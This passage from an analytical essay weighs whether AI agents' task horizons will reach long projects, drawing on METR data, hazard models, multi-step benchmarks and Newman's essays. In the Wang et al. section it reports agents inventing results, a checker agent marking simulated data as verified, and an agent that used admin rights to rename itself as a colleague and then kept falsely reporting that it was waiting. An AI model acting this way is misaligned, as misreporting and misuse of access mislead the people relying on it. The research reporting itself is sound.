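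The experiment was too small for four out of 40 to count as a clear failure. The players put in 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, and some of the problems would have taken one person longer than that. The players were also new to this way of working. Goldhaber and Evans say only that the relay was probably less efficient for inexperienced players, and Goldhaber later wrote that he could not conclude much about factored cognition in general.

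Cotra's argument would also lead us to expect this result, since she thinks hour-long tasks are the ones that hardly divide at all. If reading the notes takes ten minutes, a player with a ten-minute shift has no time left, while a worker with an 80-hour shift loses about 0.2% of it. Notes on a six-month project would be much longer, but even if they took a whole day to read, most of the 80-hour shift would remain. The relay is therefore weak evidence against dividing a long project into two-week parts, though it does show how a mistake can survive when nobody has time to understand the whole task.

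Ought (2020) then tested whether people could judge an argument when each saw only one step of it. An expert read a film review, made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations. A second expert added quotations against it. Each judge estimated whether their step held, and the claim counted as true only if every step passed. Across 49 claims, judges who saw a claim with no evidence were right 55% of the time. Accuracy rose to 65% with one layer of evidence and 69% with two.

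These figures are less encouraging than they look. Ought chose the rules for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the results, and a different choice brought the accuracy with two layers back down to 55%, compared with 51% for calling every claim false. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought could not tell whether the second layer made a real difference.

One of the errors suggests why it can be so hard to divide work cleanly. It involved a false claim that a film was about high-school activists, supported by quotations in which the characters were called "kids" and "brats". Anyone who read the whole review could tell that the characters were adults; one, for example, was a college graduate. But the clues were scattered through the text, and the second expert could not fit them into a short quotation. Ought expected arguments with more layers to help, but had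 not yet tried them. In a long project, the information that changes how someone should do their part may be just as scattered, and whoever divides the work has to notice that it matters and pass it on.

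## The argument that a project is more than its tasks

Someone who does one part of a project usually learns something about the rest of it, and that knowledge can be harder to pass on than the finished part. Steve Newman, a software engineer who helped create the program that became Google Docs, makes this point in *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, an autumn 2025 essay on his blog, Second Thoughts. After writing one piece of a large program, he understands the problem slightly better. He may have found a handy way to test that kind of code, or noticed something about the data. Some of these small insights mean little until he combines them with 20 others from elsewhere in the project and rethinks his whole approach. If a separate agent writes the piece and then loses its memory, the project gets the code without what the agent learned.

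Good notes would save some of this. But people write down what already seems important, and a nudge doesn't seem important yet. An agent could keep a full record of its work instead, though someone would have to read all the records to find the 20 nudges that belong together.

Newman also mentions radiologists, who spend more time on things like talking to patients and colleagues than on analysing images. This example is less relevant here because a talk with a patient may take ten minutes. It shows that a list of tasks can be incomplete, but not that longer work involves anything new.

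### A one-year project and a hundred-year project

Newman argues against the idea that length stops mattering once an agent has the right general skills. He quotes an unpublished forecast in which the agent moves quickly to longer tasks by applying "the same skills over and over". He thinks this underestimates large projects, and he compares two that he helped lead.

The first project took about one person-year. In 2005 Newman, Sam Schillace and Claudia Carpenter spent four months building Writely, which Google later bought and turned into Google Docs. Newman wrote the server that stored the documents, Carpenter made the toolbar, and Schillace built the web page that connected everything. Some of the work was hard, such as synchronising changes when several people edited the same document. But the three of them could keep the whole system in their heads. They fixed problems as they came up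 and didn't worry about the long-term consequences of their decisions.

The second took roughly 100 person-years. Newman founded Scalyr in 2011, and a team that grew to dozens of engineers spent ten years on a system that searches huge volumes of log data (the records programs keep of what they do) to find faults in web applications. He describes three kinds of work there:

- *Removing whole classes of fault.* Scalyr ran on thousands of servers, and the engineers could not have kept up by fixing problems one at a time. They had to look through a month of reports, spot a pattern and find a single safe change that would prevent an entire category of problem.
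- *Changing strategy.* Midway through, the largest customer left and the company struggled to find new ones. After months of discussion, the team decided that its real advantage was processing a lot of data quickly and cheaply, which had been a minor detail of the original idea. It then spent several years building on that advantage. The team had to work out which parts of the system to change, divide the changes into manageable steps and test the plan's critical assumptions early.
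- *Choosing what to measure.* Searches had to spread across thousands of servers and return in a fraction of a second, and a seemingly minor change to the code could slow them down. Recording everything would have produced too much data to handle, so the engineers had to identify the few points in the system that were worth recording.

Newman adds three abilities that large projects strain and that he thought AI systems lacked: picking out the relevant details from everything the project has generated, getting better at that particular project while working on it, and stepping back to analyse where the team gets stuck. In Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, from August 2025, he gives an example of something that only makes sense with enough time. With two months for a project, he might spend the first two weeks trying out prototypes or taking a course, which he might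 not do with only one.

Newman says he could not have run Scalyr in 2005, and that habits that worked for Writely would often have hindered him there. He expects that an agent able to handle one-year projects would similarly still find larger ones difficult.

### From a new activity to a separate ability

Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. Large projects contain activities such as changing a company's strategy.
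2. Those activities are not larger copies of anything in a short task.
3. Being good at short tasks does not supply the abilities they need.
4. So agents that master short tasks will still struggle with large projects, and growth in time horizons may slow.

Scalyr is good evidence for the first premise but much weaker evidence for the next two, because an activity can appear only in long projects without needing a separate ability. Most of Newman's examples have a plausible counterpart in an hour of debugging:

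| Activity in a large project | Possible counterpart in an hour of debugging |
|---|---|
| Preventing a whole category of faults with one change | Noticing that three failing tests have the same cause |
| Changing the company's strategy | Giving up on a fix that isn't working |
| Testing the plan's critical assumptions early | Checking that a library has a function before writing code that relies on it |
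| Choosing which points in the system to record | Putting a print statement in the right place |
| Analysing where the team gets stuck | Realising that the last three attempts were all the same idea |

The counterparts make the second premise doubtful, and they are consistent with large projects needing much more of a skill that short tasks already use. They don't prove that the abilities are the same, because an agent could be good at everything in the right-hand column and still be unable to keep a month of fault reports in mind.

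The best evidence for the third premise is Newman's career. By 2005 he had been programming for about 20 years, long enough to have learned how to run a very large project if small ones could teach it. Instead he learned by fumbling through large projects at Google and then at Scalyr. However, this is one person's recollection, and part of what he gained was knowledge rather than ability. Years of working on Scalyr's servers taught him how they fail, which even the most capable newcomer would have had to learn. An agent could start without such knowledge if it could learn it on the job.

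If agents can't learn the skills that long projects require from short tasks, developers would have to train them on long projects, which Newman expects to be slow. In the usual method, a model attempts a practice task and developers adjust the model according to whether it succeeded, which gives roughly one bit of learning per attempt. A month-long attempt would give one bit a month. Developers can run many attempts at once, and agents work faster than people, so training needn't be that slow. But someone still has to decide whether each attempt succeeded, and Newsroom America reports that this kind of training is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

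### Newman's forecast

Newman's own forecast assumes that the horizon will keep doubling at a steady rate, because he doesn't expect each doubling to be harder than the last and sees no reason for doublings to get easier. By his count, going from the two-hour horizon of the time to 100 person-years takes about 16 doublings. At seven months each, agents would reach 100 person-years in early 2035, and going from a 50% success rate to full competence might take a few more years. At four months each, they would get there in the early 2030s.

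Newman therefore disagrees with the forecasters he criticises partly about how far the trend has to go. The forecasters think a horizon of about a month might be enough to automate software engineering, whereas Newman thinks agents must be able to lead projects of 100 person-years. But much of the work at Scalyr was done in parallel. Counting the team's ten years instead of the 100 person-years would shorten the required horizon by more than three doublings, or nearly two years of progress at Newman's slower rate.

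Some important work is also much smaller. A language model researcher who read the Second Thoughts essay replied that the average project in the field takes three to four months, and that even major ones rarely take more than nine. The researcher expected that by 2028 AI would be able to automate projects that take two or three researchers three to six months. Those projects take six to 18 person-months, closer in size to Writely than to Scalyr.

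Horizons have also grown faster than Newman's slower rate implied. By May 2026, as Marcus noted, METR's figure had reached 16 hours, three doublings up from two hours. At seven months per doubling, that would have taken until mid-2027. In a spring 2026 Cognitive Revolution interview, *Vibe-Coding an Attention Firewall, w/ Steve Newman, creator of The Curve*, Newman still thought AI was well short of the judgement and discernment that go into human expertise. But he said it was "getting a little harder to maintain the courage of my convictions", and that it was frustratingly hard to give good examples of what was missing.

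### The same loop at every scale

The general-competence side can reply that all long work follows the same loop. A worker divides the work into parts and attempts one. If it succeeds, they move on to the next, and if it fails, they try again or revise the plan. A large part may need its own smaller loop. Running the loop well takes planning, a sense of which directions are promising, and the ability to divide work and notice mistakes.

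An agent that spends an hour on a failing test already revises its plans on a small scale. It lists three possible causes, tests the first and rules it out. While testing the second, it finds something unexpected in a settings file, so it drops the third and makes a new list. Scalyr's change of strategy followed the same pattern, since the team made a new plan for winning customers after the old one failed.

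If each loop divides the work into ten parts, only five levels separate a two-hour task from a project of 200,000 hours, or 100 person-years. An agent that got better at running the loop might improve at all five levels at once, and its horizon would then grow very quickly. A reader of the Redwood Research blog suggests something similar for well-specified work, guessing that most tasks divide into eight-hour ones. If they didn't, the reader asks, what would it look like for a person to "unblock" a week-long ball of complexity? The idea seems to be that a person rescues a stuck agent by doing a shorter piece of work, which a good enough agent could also do.

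The same arithmetic also supports Newman's argument, though. A project of that size contains 100,000 two-hour tasks but only one overall plan, which the team might revise a few times in ten years. An agent would get plenty of practice at the short tasks but almost none at revising the overall plan. The loop is also so general that it loosely fits bacteria becoming resistant to an antibiotic, even though bacteria have no plan. Revising a plan can mean suspecting a different line of code or deciding what a company should sell, and an agent that is good at one may be bad at the other.

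Newman also suggests why time horizons could grow steadily even if long projects require separate skills. Tasks contain subtasks of every size, from writing one line of code to designing the architecture for a month's work, and tasks of the same length contain different mixes. The higher-level skills would then become important gradually, without a visible break in the trend.

### What a month adds

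Whether the loop stays the same depends on how a month-long project differs from an hour of debugging. One difference is that feedback can come later. An agent can run a test and learn within seconds whether a fix worked, whereas Scalyr's team committed to a strategy that would take years to carry out. Testing assumptions early shortens the wait, but the team has to know which assumptions matter. Some long projects still have fast feedback, such as a month-long coding job with a good set of tests.

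Decisions can also be harder to reverse. After a larger company bought Newman's in 2021, his team had to replace the data engine inside the buyer's main product while the buyer was preparing to go public, when a disruption would have done the most harm. In a list that Witkin quotes, METR acknowledged that very few of its tasks penalize mistakes and that few require careful use of a limited resource. But a short test could measure caution too, since someone can delete a customer database in a second.

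Other people's needs also matter more in long projects. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) points out that tasks at work often connect to other tasks, that goals may change along the way, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was done well. When Newman's team replaced the data engine, nobody understood the whole product. The team had to estimate the next year's cloud-computing bill without knowing how much data customers had or what kinds of searches they ran, and the few engineers who might have known were too busy to help. Newman said in 2026 that he would now have an agent run 100 investigations and summarise the results. Agents doing short tasks could therefore have supplied much of the missing information. Newman would still have checked their reasoning for flaws, though, and would not have trusted them to write the new engine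 without close supervision.

The knowledge gained during a project is the factor most likely to grow with the project's length, because there is more of it to accumulate and combine. Current models don't learn from their work as people do, since their training ends before anyone uses them. They can reread a transcript or notes, but Newman doubts that this will be enough for large projects. If he is right, long projects need a kind of learning that short tasks seldom require. But agents may need no new ability if better notes and more memory solve the problem.

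Agents can speed up large projects without leading them. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at almost twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. The estimate counts against Newman's doubt that partial automation would have drastic effects. It doesn't test his main claim, because METR heard that research was advancing mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions.

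In 2025 Newman suspected that nobody understood very well which additional skills long projects require. Until someone names them, it is hard to test whether agents have them. Four candidates come up repeatedly in these examples:

- *Planning and scoping*: setting the limits of the work and deciding what has to happen first.
- *Dividing effort*: deciding how much time and money each part deserves, and when to stop spending on an approach that is failing.
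- *Revising goals*: noticing that the original aim no longer makes sense and choosing a better one, as Scalyr did.
- *Judging completion*: deciding whether the work is good enough when no test can settle it. Newman sometimes reaches the end of a large project worried that he has built something in his workshop that won't fit through the door, and sometimes he has.

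## How much failure on long tasks comes from accumulated errors

Agents could fail at long tasks even if they have every skill the tasks require, because small chances of error add up over many steps. If that is the main cause, making fewer errors at ordinary steps will eventually be enough to complete long projects, as the general-competence view predicts.

If an agent has probability p of completing each step and the steps are independent, its chance of completing n steps is p^n. An agent that completes 99% of its steps has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, and one that completes 99.9% has an even chance of finishing a 693-step task. The second agent can handle tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success, although the two would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

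Only errors that the agent never repairs count here. An agent that makes errors on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine in ten of them also has a fatal error rate of 0.1%, so it also lasts 693 steps. Failures on long tasks can therefore come from a weakness at noticing errors as well as a tendency to make them, and the success rate alone doesn't show which is the cause.

### A half-life for agents

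METR measures tasks in human time rather than steps. Suppose that each hour of human work takes the agent m steps, so its success rate on a task of t hours is p^(mt). Let T50 be the 50% horizon, which means that p^(m·T50) = 1/2. Raising both sides to the power t/T50 gives:

S(t) = p^(mt) = 2^(−t/T50)

Toby Ord's 2025 model assumes that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same risk of failing in every hour of work. The agent's chance of success then halves each time the task gets longer by T50, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so Ord treats T50 as the agent's half-life.

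Given T50, the formula also determines the horizon at any other success rate. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives t = T50 × log₂(1.25), or 0.32 × T50. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, so its 80% horizon should be about 3.9 hours and its 99% horizon about ten minutes.

Kwa and colleagues (2025) found shorter 80% horizons than this, between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% horizons. At those ratios, Opus 4.6 would have an 80% horizon of two to three hours. The gap is smaller for some models. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) re-analysed METR's runs, and its estimated slopes for o3 and GPT-5 imply ratios of 0.27 and 0.29.

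A lower ratio means a flatter curve. The agent fails more often on short tasks than a constant hazard predicts, and succeeds more often on tasks beyond its 50% horizon. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the difference is small near 12 hours and enormous at a month:

| Length of task | Success with a constant hazard | Success on METR's curve, with β at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 84% | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
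| 24 hours | 25% | 33% |
| 48 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 167 hours (one month) | 0.006% | 7% |

Nobody has tested the figures in the bottom row, and they depend largely on the choice of curve. The 80% figures are also less reliable than they look. METR fits a single two-parameter curve to all of an agent's results, so better results on very hard tasks can lower the agent's estimated 80% horizon even if its results on easier tasks stay the same. According to Zhao, a re-analysis by Jonas Moss that let tasks of equal length differ in difficulty changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. Checking the predicted 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, far more than METR has.

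### What a flat curve can and cannot show

A flatter curve is evidence against the idea that every task consists of the same kind of independent step. It doesn't prove that agents lack a skill, because differences between tasks can also flatten the curve.

As an extreme case, imagine an agent that always solves half the tasks of every length and never solves the other half, perhaps because those tasks require knowledge of cryptography or a tool that the agent doesn't have. Its success rate is 50% on both one-minute and one-month tasks. Errors don't accumulate, and length has no effect.

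A less extreme mixture can make the hazard seem to fall even when it is constant on each task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of two hours on half of all tasks and 50 hours on the other half. It fails 15% of all tasks in the first hour. By the thirteenth hour, it has failed almost all the tasks with the shorter half-life, so nearly every surviving run is on a task with the longer one, and only about 2% of the surviving runs fail in that hour.

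This matters because researchers have reported such a fall. In January 2026, Fergus Hamilton fitted METR's results with a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the timescale. The hazard rises if κ is above 1, stays constant if it is 1, and falls if it is below 1. Zhao reports that Hamilton's κ was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. With a κ of 0.6, the hazard ten hours into a task is 40% of the hazard one hour in; with 0.37, it is 23%. In February, Ord withdrew his hypothesis of a constant hazard and concluded that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

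A falling hazard would help with long projects, since an agent that got through the first day would probably get through the second. But these analyses compare results across different tasks rather than tracking the risk of failure within a single run. Ord noted in 2025 that averaging over tasks with different half-lives would make the hazard appear to fall. Zhao proves that curves of this shape, however accurately measured, are also compatible with a constant or even rising hazard on every task.

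### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs of the same task can help test whether the hazard is constant. If it is, an agent's chance of succeeding on both of two runs should equal its chance of succeeding once at a task twice as long. Two one-hour runs, for example, carry the same two hours of risk as one two-hour run. This holds even if half-lives differ between tasks, provided the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.

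If the hazard is constant, the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four should be a quarter of its ordinary 50% horizon. Zhao cites a study by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría that used METR's data and found it was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4, depending on the version of the task suite. An agent that has solved a task once is therefore more likely to solve it again than a constant hazard implies.

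Drew Nguyen and William Fithian's re-analysis of METR's data supports the same conclusion. Every run had the same result for 83% of agent-task pairs, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent. Much of the failure therefore depends on the particular task, and retrying would not fix it.

Zhao's own test found no agent whose hazard clearly fell during a task. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the results suggested a rising hazard. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. When Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise.

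Even a clear rise could have two explanations. Errors might compound as a run goes on, or tasks that take people longer might be harder for agents than the extra time alone would suggest. Zhao's result also depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, such as the assumption that longer tasks do not vary more in difficulty than shorter ones. The curves therefore do not show how much of the failure comes from accumulated errors. To find out, researchers have to lengthen a task without making its steps harder.

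### Errors that lead to more errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave a model a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At each turn they named some of the words, and the model had to look up the numbers and add them to a running total. The model had all the knowledge it needed and never had to decide what to do next, so any failure was a failure to carry out the plan.

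Larger models kept an accurate total for many more turns than smaller ones, even where the smaller ones were nearly perfect on a single turn. This is expected if every step has the same independent chance of success, p, because the chance of getting n steps right is then p^n. But accuracy on each step also fell as the run got longer, which a constant p cannot explain.

The researchers then separated two possible causes. A long run gives the model both more text and more of its own mistakes to read. They rewrote the history of a run so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy on a later turn. Accuracy dropped somewhat even when every earlier answer was correct, so length alone did some harm. It dropped further as the share of wrong answers rose, so mistakes in the history made the models more likely to make new ones.

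Making the models larger did not remove this effect, but letting them reason before each answer largely did. Short tasks hide this weakness, and overcoming it looks like a separate ability, but developers presumably didn't fix it by training models on long sessions of addition. That favours the general-competence view here, at least when the model can work out each answer afresh. In a real project, later work may depend on a mistaken early design decision, and reasoning carefully about the next step doesn't undo it.

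### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a test of how far an agent can get if the software around it deals with errors. The task is the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 moves, or 1,048,575.

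The system treated each move as a separate task, chose among several answers by vote, and completed the whole solution without a mistake. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially. A few moves were harder and needed many more rounds, but the errors varied enough between attempts for the right answer to win every time. A simpler rule, which accepts the first answer to collect a set number of votes, also produced a perfect solution.

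Arithmetic shows why voting helps so much. Suppose each answer is right 99.9% of the time. With one answer per move, the chance of finishing is 0.999 to the power 1,048,575, which is effectively zero. Now suppose the first answer to receive three votes wins. If errors are independent, a wrong answer wins about once in 100 million moves, even if all the wrong answers agree. The chance of finishing the puzzle is then 99%.

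An agent can therefore complete a very long piece of work despite small random errors, so long as the work divides into steps this simple. In this puzzle, a short rule gives every correct move. The position of the disks also contains everything the next worker needs to know, whereas in the relay experiment with programmers, players sometimes spent their whole ten minutes reading notes.

Voting also depends on mistakes being random. Suppose that on one move in 10,000, a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Under the three-vote rule, the wrong answer would win on 68% of those moves. A million-move puzzle contains about a hundred of them, so the system would almost certainly fail. In a product launch, many copies of the same model might agree to build a feature that nobody wants. The agreement between METR's repeated runs suggests that models often repeat their mistakes on less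 artificial tasks.

### The same subtask, alone and inside a project

Evidence from whole projects is newer. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) tested agents on 32 everyday projects collected from people with varied backgrounds. The agents worked in a simulated world with 70 web applications and 194 services that keep track of changes. Each project had several subtasks, and later ones depended on decisions, calculated values and files from earlier ones. Projects could take thousands of steps, and each had an average of 195 scoring criteria.

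The strongest model fully completed 31.5% of the subtasks with a minimal scaffold and 38.5% with a more elaborate one. No combination of model and scaffold completed any project.

The zero is weak evidence that projects require further skills. If a project had only five subtasks, and an agent had an independent 38.5% chance of completing each, it would complete all five 0.8% of the time. Across 32 projects, that gives an expected total of about 0.27 completed projects. An agent this unreliable on subtasks would be expected to finish no projects even if they required no further skills.

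Chua made a more useful comparison by giving agents some of a project's subtasks on their own, with identical scoring criteria. The agents did substantially better on them than when they met the same subtasks as part of the complete project. A simple chain of independent tasks cannot produce that result, because an agent would be as likely to complete each task within the chain as outside it.

An agent may score lower on a full project than on its separate subtasks for at least three reasons. It may build on an earlier error, such as booking a hotel in the sixth subtask to fit a budget it got wrong in the second. It may have to work with a long and cluttered history, which lowered accuracy even in the addition experiment. Or it may lack an ability that only the full project requires, such as keeping track of which earlier decisions still apply. The first two would lower scores even for an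 agent with all the skills that projects need, so the drop doesn't establish that long projects require skills that short tasks do not.

Correcting the agent's earlier work before each subtask, while leaving its long history in place, would help show why performance drops. Inherited errors would be the cause if the drop disappeared, but length or a missing ability would be more likely if it remained.

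*Take It From Here* (Chen, 2026) made a similar correction for software projects by having agents take over a project already under way. The agents received the full history of earlier conversations, the current state of the project and a new request. They had to work out which requirements still applied, update them and make the change. Across six combinations of model and scaffold and 37 requests, they delivered everything required in only about 11 of 222 attempts (4.95%).

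When Chen supplied a correct list of the requirements, complete deliveries rose only to 8.11%, or about 18 attempts. Misunderstood requirements therefore explain little of the failure on their own. The project still built in 96% of attempts, and its existing features still passed their tests in 91%, but the new work passed its tests in only 9%. The agents seem to have failed mainly at implementing the requested change, which a single task could also reveal. This is little evidence that projects require a special skill, and the failure is also hard to attribute to errors carried over from earlier in the conversation.

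### Where errors enter a run

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. For each run, they identified the earliest error that led to the failure, traced how it spread, and checked whether anything in the record contradicted it.

They introduce their method with a run that shows how this can happen. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code, then copy the code and start a server. It had administrator rights in the company's chat program, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply.

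In the runs with numbered steps, the first error typically came 18% of the way through. The most common kind was a wrong decision made with adequate information (42%), followed by invented facts or results (26%) and misread or ignored observations (11%).

Errors this early are evidence against the idea that agents work well for hours and then slip. If the chance of a fatal error were the same at every point in a run and half the runs failed, the typical fatal error would come about 41% of the way through. This comparison is rough, because a constant chance of error would also put the typical error early if the agents failed nearly all their tasks. A stuck agent can also keep running for a long time, as the one waiting for Alex Turner did, which makes its first error look earlier as a share of the run.

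The runs also offered many chances to recover. In 72% of runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Sometimes an agent mentioned the problem and carried on, as when a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. In 31% of runs, an agent or a tool flagged that something was wrong, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agents replanned their next action but kept the false assumption that had caused the problem.

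This is evidence that errors persist and spread, but a language model did the annotation, and Wang and colleagues had no human answers to their own questions to check it against. In 88 runs where humans had already labeled the decisive mistake, the model's choice was within one step of the human label 59% of the time. The study also covered only failed runs. Successful runs may contain just as many early errors and ignored warnings, in which case neither would explain why the others failed.

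In 26 of 58 failed runs by one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Someone counting failures on long tasks could easily blame these on the agents' planning or judgement.

The runs were also much shorter than a project. The typical run had nine steps in one of the two main groups and 33 in the other, and the agents were mostly answering questions. So the tendency to ignore contrary evidence does not appear only after weeks of work. Noticing mistakes seems to be a skill that tasks of every length use and that long projects need more of, because an early mistake has more time to spread.

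Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to the moment before its first error would have fixed only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have gone back and followed the same bad plan.

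## Messy tasks compared with huge but fully specified ones

Real projects are usually both long and vague, so when an agent fails at one, either could be the reason. Researchers have tried to study the two separately. METR rated its tasks, which are short compared with real projects, for vagueness and other kinds of messiness. Other researchers have given agents enormous jobs in which almost nothing was vague.

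### METR's 16 features of messy work

Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that could make real work harder than test tasks. A task's messiness score is the number of these features it has. Two contractors and a researcher rated the tasks that take people a minute or longer. The features fall into rough groups:

| Kind of messiness | Features |
|---|---|
| Unclear aims | The instructions leave out part of what counts towards the score; a result can meet the stated conditions and still be useless; a person does some of the scoring |
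| Weak feedback | The agent has no ready-made way to check its work; it is hard to tell whether the agent caused an effect |
| Costly mistakes | A resource can run out; starting again is difficult; an early mistake can do permanent damage; an opponent exploits weak play |
| Changing surroundings | Things change even if the agent does nothing; several things need coordinating in real time |
| Unfamiliar ground | The agent has to go and find information; the task has an unusual constraint |
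| Changes to the agent | The agent has to modify itself or its tools; it has to improve its own general performance |
| Origin | The task comes from real work or represents it, and nobody has simplified it |

Several of these are close to the abilities that long projects need. For example, a task might ask for a small language model with a low error rate. A model that takes a minute to produce each word could qualify, but nobody would want it, so the agent has to work out what the person actually wants. If the instructions don't specify how the scorer weighs speed against accuracy, the agent has to choose a sensible balance. An agent with only a few queries to a checking program has to decide when to use them, which is a small version of dividing effort across a project.

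But no feature covers whether the goal changes during the work or whether the agent has to decide what the work includes. A task could score fairly high and still leave out much of what Newman's team did at Scalyr.

### What the 2025 analysis found

METR's tasks had a mean messiness score of 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. For the HCAST tasks, the researchers compared agents' actual success rates with the rates predicted from task length. At equal length, each extra messiness feature lowered success by about 8.1 percentage points. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain (R² = 0.25).

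Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks of less than an hour rose by 40 percentage points for both the cleaner and the messier tasks. There was no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

People who think long projects require separate skills can cite the first result, that messiness made tasks harder in a way that length did not capture, since projects are much messier than anything METR tested. Witkin argues that METR's headline should have been the results for the messier half of the tasks, because those tasks are closer to real software work. No model in the graph of those results succeeded at more than 30% of the tasks. However, messier tasks also tended to be longer, so length must explain part of the low success rates.

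The general-competence side can cite the second result. If messy tasks needed an ability that ordinary progress does not bring, success on them should have stalled while success on clean tasks rose. It did not stall, so messiness looks more like a delay. Each messiness feature lowers success by 8.1 points, and agents gained 40 points in 28 months, so one feature amounts to a little under six months of progress. A research paper has about six to 12 more features than the average METR task, so agents would reach it roughly three to five and a half years after an average task of the same length. This calculation extrapolates too far beyond the data to serve as a forecast. The same linear extrapolation would put success on the paper 47 to 96 points lower than on the average task, which for many agents means below zero.

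The finding of equal progress is the more useful of the two, but it covers a narrow range of messiness. Tasks had a mean of 3.2 of the features, so the messier half probably includes many with only three or four, which makes this a comparison of clean tasks with slightly less clean ones.

There were also very few short tasks with high messiness scores, which makes the effects of length and messiness hard to separate. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged choosing the features partly because they expected models at the time to struggle with them. That would exaggerate how much messiness lowers performance, and make the score less useful for models released much later.

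Another problem is that what makes a task messy for a person may not make it harder for an agent, so a count of features that people recognise can only be a rough guide. In a small experiment, researchers took a task that involved finding a fact in a collection of documents, gave the files and folders meaningless names, and made the question less specific. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for that phrase, found nothing because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed. Without that phrase in the question, it searched more widely.

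The best model in this analysis, o3, had a horizon of less than two hours. It would be hard to answer the question for current agents using METR's later suite. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) identifies the choice of tasks, which differ in topic and messiness, as the most important source of uncertainty. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) also reports that the suite has relatively few tasks that the latest models cannot do. If agents succeed at nearly every task, clean or messy, the gap in success rates will shrink, but we will learn little from that about messier work.

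Transcripts from the 2025 study suggest which features make tasks harder for agents. Two of the hardest tasks for their length asked agents to work out a hidden function when they had to use probes sparingly. The goal was clear, but agents could not easily check whether a guess was right. Agents were also slow to look for information. The instructions for one task mentioned a file that explained how to use a program's interface, but agents typically guessed at the commands and read the file only after getting an error. That can happen in the first minute of a task, so this is another skill that a short test exercises.

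### Months of work that an agent can check

In early 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave agents two software projects that were easy and cheap to check but that he thought would take people three to 30 person-years. The agents did what looked like three to 12 months of useful work on them. One result matched or beat a large closed-source program in some respects, though it had bugs and lacked some features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program of its kind. Both had low-quality code. Greenblatt did not name the projects, so other people can't check his estimates.

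From this and similar demonstrations, Greenblatt tentatively put the 50% horizon at between a month and several years for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. That was about 20 times as long as the horizon on METR's suite, whereas he had expected a factor of four. Twenty times Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon is 240 hours, or six 40-hour weeks. He also thought that horizons on AI companies' internal tasks were two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. On his figures, the same agents have horizons 40 to 60 times longer on the easily checked software tasks than on the companies' internal tasks.

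He attributes the long horizons to a loop. The agent writes a set of tests, runs its program against them, fixes something that fails and runs them again. It can repeat this for as long as somebody pays. A bad decision wastes time but rarely ruins the project, because a later test exposes it. Several agents can also write tests separately, so that one agent's misunderstanding doesn't mislead the rest.

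The loop works only when small fixes add up to a good program. Greenblatt thinks it works less well for software that depends on clever algorithms or on many processes running at once, where the programmer has to understand the whole program before building its parts.

He distinguishes tasks that an agent can easily check for itself, tasks that developers can check when training or testing a model but the agent cannot, and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. He thinks performance drops much more between the first kind and the second than between the second and the third. Developers can train models on the first two kinds, so if he is right, much of the advantage on the first kind comes from feedback during the work.

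An agent with a long 50% horizon can also fail often on much shorter tasks. Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026 agents would have a 50% horizon of years or decades on such tasks, but a 90% horizon more like hours or days. If the hazard were constant, the 90% horizon would be 15% of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of one year would have a 90% horizon of nearly two months. Greenblatt thinks failure depends mostly on the particular task, as METR's repeated runs also suggest.

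Before the agents started, Greenblatt spent one to two hours writing guidance on what to pursue, how to measure progress and what infrastructure to use. Those hours are at most 0.4% of three months' work, and he reused much of the guidance for other tasks, but it did include some of the scoping.

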